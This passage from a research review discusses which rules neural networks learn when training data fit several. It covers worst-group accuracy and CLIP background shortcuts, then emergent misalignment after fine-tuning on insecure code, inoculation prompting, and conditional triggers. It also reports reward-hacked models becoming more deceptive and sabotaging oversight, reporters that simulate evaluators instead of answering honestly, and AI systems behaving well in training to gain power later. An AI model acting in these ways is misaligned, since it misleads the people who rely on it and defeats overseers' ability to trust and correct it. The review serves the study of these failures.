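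The shortcut may also have helped because, in these tasks, a network has to learn which numbers are odd to use either the shortcut or the full rule. When the two-layer network was ranking numbers by size most strongly, as the shortcut requires, it already represented oddness almost as well as it did when it succeeded. In Waterbirds, by contrast, learning to recognise water does not teach a network about the shape of a duck. Chou and Hoang did not test discarding or reweighting data, so their results do not justify leaving a dataset like it unbalanced.

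### Larger pretrained networks

Much of the evidence that size does no harm comes from pretrained networks. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network under standard training. Larger networks were never clearly worse on the worst group. When pretrained, they were better on Waterbirds and MNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA, or on any of the datasets when the networks were trained from scratch.

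These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger networks did worse only with reweighting. The results also suggest that the benefit of size comes partly from pretraining. On Waterbirds, most of a network's ability to recognise birds comes from ImageNet, and a larger network probably learns better bird features there before training on any biased data.

LaBonte and colleagues compared networks with 3.4 million to 101 million weights, all pretrained on the same data. When the classes were balanced in a suitable way, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among networks that fitted the training set perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. The latter were not over-parameterised for their data, so extra weights may still have been improving their fit to rare examples. Without balancing, or with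 an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the networks grew.

### Size and data in CLIP

CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, make it easier to separate size from data, because researchers have trained several sizes on the same collections. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, compared their accuracy on photographs of animals against common and less common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. In this table, the networks grow from ViT-B to ViT-L to ViT-bigG:

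| Network | Training data | Common background | Less common background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
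| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Among networks trained on the same data, larger ones lost less accuracy when the background changed. Training on five times as much LAION data made little difference, but training on the more carefully filtered DataComp collection reduced the loss considerably. A ViT-L trained on DataComp lost less accuracy than the much larger ViT-bigG trained on LAION.

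A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the background. On the larger LAION collection, ViT-B made 1.75 times as many errors on less common backgrounds as on common ones, and ViT-bigG made 1.85 times as many. ViT-bigG made fewer errors in both groups, by roughly the same proportion, so it may just be better at recognising animals. *From What to How* (2025) similarly reports that larger CLIP models were better at rejecting both images that contained only a shortcut for a class and images of unrelated classes.

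The evidence on data quality is more consistent. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concludes that CLIP is robust to natural changes in images mainly because of what its training data contain, rather than the amount of data or the use of captions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that models trained on curated data rely less on backgrounds, and that size alone does not guarantee robustness. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) compares ordinary image classifiers with the same architecture and finds that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet can make them less vulnerable to shortcuts.

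### Rare patterns in language models

The benefit of size is clearer when a network is too small to learn everything in its data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on the same text, adding examples of two invented tasks at controlled rates. One task was to compare two symbols by a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also gave correct answers for pairs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the examples.

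In a simplified linear version, Huang and colleagues prove that a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the largest product of task frequency and feature strength. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, while a rare task makes up 5% and has one feature of strength 1. The products are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06 for the common task's features and 0.05 for the rare task's feature. A network with room for four features therefore never keeps the rare task's feature, however much data it is trained on, but a network with room for five keeps it.

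Small networks in these experiments learned a little from each batch of rare examples, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote the same weights. In large networks, the common tasks soon produced little gradient, so what the network had learned from the rare examples survived until the next batch. This resembles shortcut saturation, but Huang and colleagues' rare tasks did not conflict with the common ones. An image of a waterbird on land contradicts the rule that works for most images, and a network with enough capacity can memorise that image instead of changing the rule.

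Extra parameters can therefore have opposite effects. They help a network that can't yet fit its data to learn rare patterns, but once a network can fit its data, they also let it follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Large language models usually can't fit all their pretraining data, but fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three sizes learned accidental patterns in those examples, such as leaving out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

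## Which rule language models learn when the training data fits several

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow fault does not specify how it should behave on other tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

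At least three rules fit the training examples, all of which are of the first kind in this table:

| Rule | Coding request | Ordinary question | Ordinary question that resembles the training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | insecure code | harmless answer | harmless answer |
| Broad | insecure code | harmful answer | harmful answer |
| Conditional | insecure code | harmless answer | harmful answer |

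Even on the eight selected questions, only one answer in five was misaligned, so the model did not follow the broad rule consistently. But a model that had learned only the narrow rule would have given almost no misaligned answers.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced it and also found it after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct answers to the same questions did not cause it. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

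The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Graders that rewarded wrong answers made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned too. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that the model already represented the broad behaviour and that training only selected it. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

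### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with showing that the broad solution is easier for a model. Turner and colleagues had earlier suggested that it is also more stable. If so, ordinary changes to training should rarely produce the narrow rule, and two other studies support this. One of them, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules, tested on one model and one dataset, improved behaviour outside the training data while fitting that data equally well.

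Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice or flattery in one field, then measured the same fault in other fields. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of faulty answers in the training field and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another. Across models and training settings, the two shares roughly followed

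$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.6$. A model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the training field would then give them 16% of the time in the other field, and at 90% the figure would be 41%. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line. These settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

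Changing which layers were trained had more effect. For the spread of unsafe advice from medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. With $\alpha=-1$ as before, lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce the spread at 90% from 41% to 31%. However, the choice of layers made little difference to flattery, which spread almost completely to other fields. The line for unsafe advice also predicted the results for models left out of the fit only moderately well.

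Pretraining may explain why the broad rule is so easy to learn. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. On the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a model that had already learned what villains are like would need few extra bits to encode a rule such as "answer like a villain".

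Nadaf tested this idea in a model with 14 billion weights. He ran the model on the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences in four unrelated fields overlapped far more than random directions would. Blocking the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.

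The experiment shows that this model's misalignment depended on directions that existed before fine-tuning. But blocking those directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment does not show that the model would learn the narrow rule if the broad one were unavailable.

### Changing the prompt changes the rule

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Broad misalignment largely disappeared. The answers in the training data were the same, but they no longer suggested that the assistant meant harm.

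Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same idea to control which of two traits a model learned when the traits always occurred together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, and it learned both traits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it for the test. The resulting model answered in English, often in capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

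Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This is like deliberate gradient starvation, because the model can already predict the Spanish words from the prompt, so they produce little gradient. The content of the instruction matters. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviours. An instruction that was about writing code but did not mention errors had no such effect.

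The method also works on a shortcut like those in the image experiments. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a language model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions about a different topic worked much less well, so whoever writes the prompt has to know the shortcut. Small differences in wording can also matter. In another task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

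The narrow rule and the conditional one both give harmless answers to ordinary questions, so those questions cannot show which rule these models learned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, therefore asked questions formatted like the training prompts. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar educational explanation. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o. In Nadaf's model, the educational version did not reduce misalignment even on ordinary questions.

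Mixing in harmless examples produced a larger gap. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. After Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 harmless examples, the Python instruction still produced misaligned answers, but only 0.41% of the time.

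Inoculation can also leave a model with a conditional rule, and the range of prompts that trigger it depends partly on chance. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never did and others did 90% of the time, although the runs differed only in their random seed, as in the BERT experiments. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character sometimes triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if its activations resemble those of the training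 prompt, and that similarity between the prompts' text predicts this less well.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two small language models four behaviours, each under 15 instructions, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. A behaviour tended to spread further beyond its instruction if, before training, that instruction produced activations close to the model's default state. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly the behaviour stayed with its instruction was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

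To test whether this closeness was a cause, the researchers first trained a model to answer under a "playful" instruction as it would with no instruction, then taught it to flatter users under the playful instruction. The gap in flattery between that instruction and others was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. For a habit of mentioning goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so closeness explains some behaviours better than others.

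### True answers and predicted human answers

When people supply the labels, a rule that predicts their answers can fit the training data better than the truth does. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and people train it on cases they can judge with confidence.

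The intended reporter is a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's own information about the vault into human terms. The alternative is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, but they disagree if a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody watching could tell. People can't simply add such conflict examples to the training data, because they can't label them correctly.

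Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Suppose people make predictable mistakes in 2% of cases. On the compression account, correcting the direct translator's answers to match the labels takes about 0.14 bits per example. Even if the human simulator takes 10,000 bits more to describe, it gives the shorter description of the labels after about 71,000 examples. Collecting more labels of the same kind would then favour the wrong rule. (Purely random mistakes would not have this effect, since a human simulator couldn't predict them either.)

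The human simulator may also be the simpler rule from the start. One proposed remedy is to reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator looks only at the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being any more truthful. The reporter could work out which situations a person would think possible, then use the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among them. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's information, this strategy is also simpler than translating it.

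In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that feedback based only on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback in training is correct. As in the two-row X-ray example, this is because an honest system and one that predicts its evaluator can behave identically throughout training. The theorem shows that training can produce a system that predicts its evaluator, but not how likely this is.

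In a small example of a model learning the wrong rule, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution. The training answers praised the user, agreed, and then worked through the problem. Checking the solution and always agreeing with the user would therefore give the same verdict on every training problem. On new problems where the user was wrong, the trained model often agreed anyway. Telling the model during training that the user was correct usually made it agree with wrong solutions less often.

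A model that gives a wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover correct answers from a model's activations on prompts with the name. This supports the view that networks can learn the intended features and underuse them. But the model had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, so training required it to keep that ability. A human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, might never work out the truth in cases where the person would be wrong.

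*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model how good the oversight is during training, across a range of qualities, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This method uses the differences between good and bad labels. It still depends on how the model generalises to an evaluator better than any in training, which the training data do not determine either.

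### Counting the unintended rules

Some people argue that a trained AI system will probably have goals its developers did not intend, because many different goals could lead a system to do well in training and only a few of them are the intended ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument of this kind in a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the number of possible outcomes matters little, because training is not equally likely to produce each one.

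Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support the reply. Their networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple, whereas we would expect almost no generalisation if we only counted the functions that fit the training data.

But an inductive bias can favour an unintended rule as easily as the intended one. Nearly every run on the joined digits and photographs learned to use the digit, so training predictably produced an unintended rule. A better counting argument would weight each rule by how likely training is to find it. Its conclusion would depend on whether the bias towards simple rules is strong enough to outweigh the number of complex alternatives, and on whether the intended rule is simple.

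Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the bias could favour an unintended rule even when the training data single out the intended one. They use *singular learning theory*, which describes how Bayesian inference chooses between regions of a network's weights. Suppose a simple, unintended solution has an average loss that is higher by $\Delta\ell$, and the intended solution is more complex by $\Delta\lambda$. For a large number of examples $n$, the odds are roughly

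$$\log\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{intended})}\approx\Delta\lambda\,\log n-\Delta\ell\,n.$$

The measure of complexity, $\lambda$, is lower for solutions surrounded by a broad region of low loss. If the simpler of two solutions has a $\lambda$ that is lower by 50 but an average loss that is higher by 0.01, it remains more probable until there are about 54,500 examples. If both fit equally well, more data makes the simpler one even more probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect many such simple alternatives, because human values involve many special cases, and a rule that ignores some of them would still fit most of the training data.

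The argument concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. In support of the argument, its proponents cite work by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one that fitted the training data better. However, the simple solution was the one that generalised, while the complex one relied on memorisation. The theory predicts a preference for simplicity, but whether a simple rule is dangerous depends on the task.

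Nadaf's measurements don't settle whether the theory applies to emergent misalignment. He looked for unusual flatness in the loss along directions linked to a reckless or careful speaker, and found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along them as along random directions. But he measured the loss around the model before fine-tuning, whereas the theory compares two solutions that training might reach.

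### What pretraining and rewards change

The image experiments usually concern a shortcut in the input, such as a background or a digit. In emergent misalignment, the competing rules differ in how broadly a behaviour applies, and one rule seems to be easier to learn largely because of the pretraining text. Pretraining mainly supplied the core feature in the Waterbirds experiments, but in a language model it can also supply the unintended rule.

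*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, in a simple kind of linear network, the solution fine-tuning reaches can depend on what the network learned in pretraining. It also depends on the relative scale of the network's starting weights, even though that scale does not affect which function pretraining favours. Testing what a pretrained model does may therefore not be enough to predict which rule it will learn in fine-tuning.

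Reinforcement learning also changes the training data. An image dataset has a fixed share of conflict examples, but a model that learns from rewards produces the answers that the grader scores. Rewards can't reinforce a way of cheating that the model never tries. If the model tries one and fools the grader, it cheats more often, and later training rewards the cheating more often. The model's initial behaviour should therefore matter more. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared ordinary models with versions that had not had safety training. Rewards for wrong answers made the versions without safety training more misaligned than the ordinary models, but fine-tuning on written examples affected both about equally.

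Training a model on its own answers may also make inoculation safer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. When the training answers came from another model, repeating the instruction later made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they came from GPT-4.1 itself, the figure was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. The method did not help one of the other models tested. The experiment simulates only part of reinforcement learning, though Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in the reinforcement learning of its production models.

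Zhao and colleagues tested a different remedy in reinforcement learning. Their models learned to cheat on 42% to 55% of tasks. When the researchers added a penalty for changing how the model responds under a chosen reference instruction, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tested, and the models still became more accurate. The rewards therefore allowed a solution with almost no cheating, but training without the penalty did not produce it.

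Developers have seen behaviour spread this way in a deployed chatbot. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report on a model that had earned rewards for using metaphors about creatures while playing a "nerdy" character. The habit spread to its other characters, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations.
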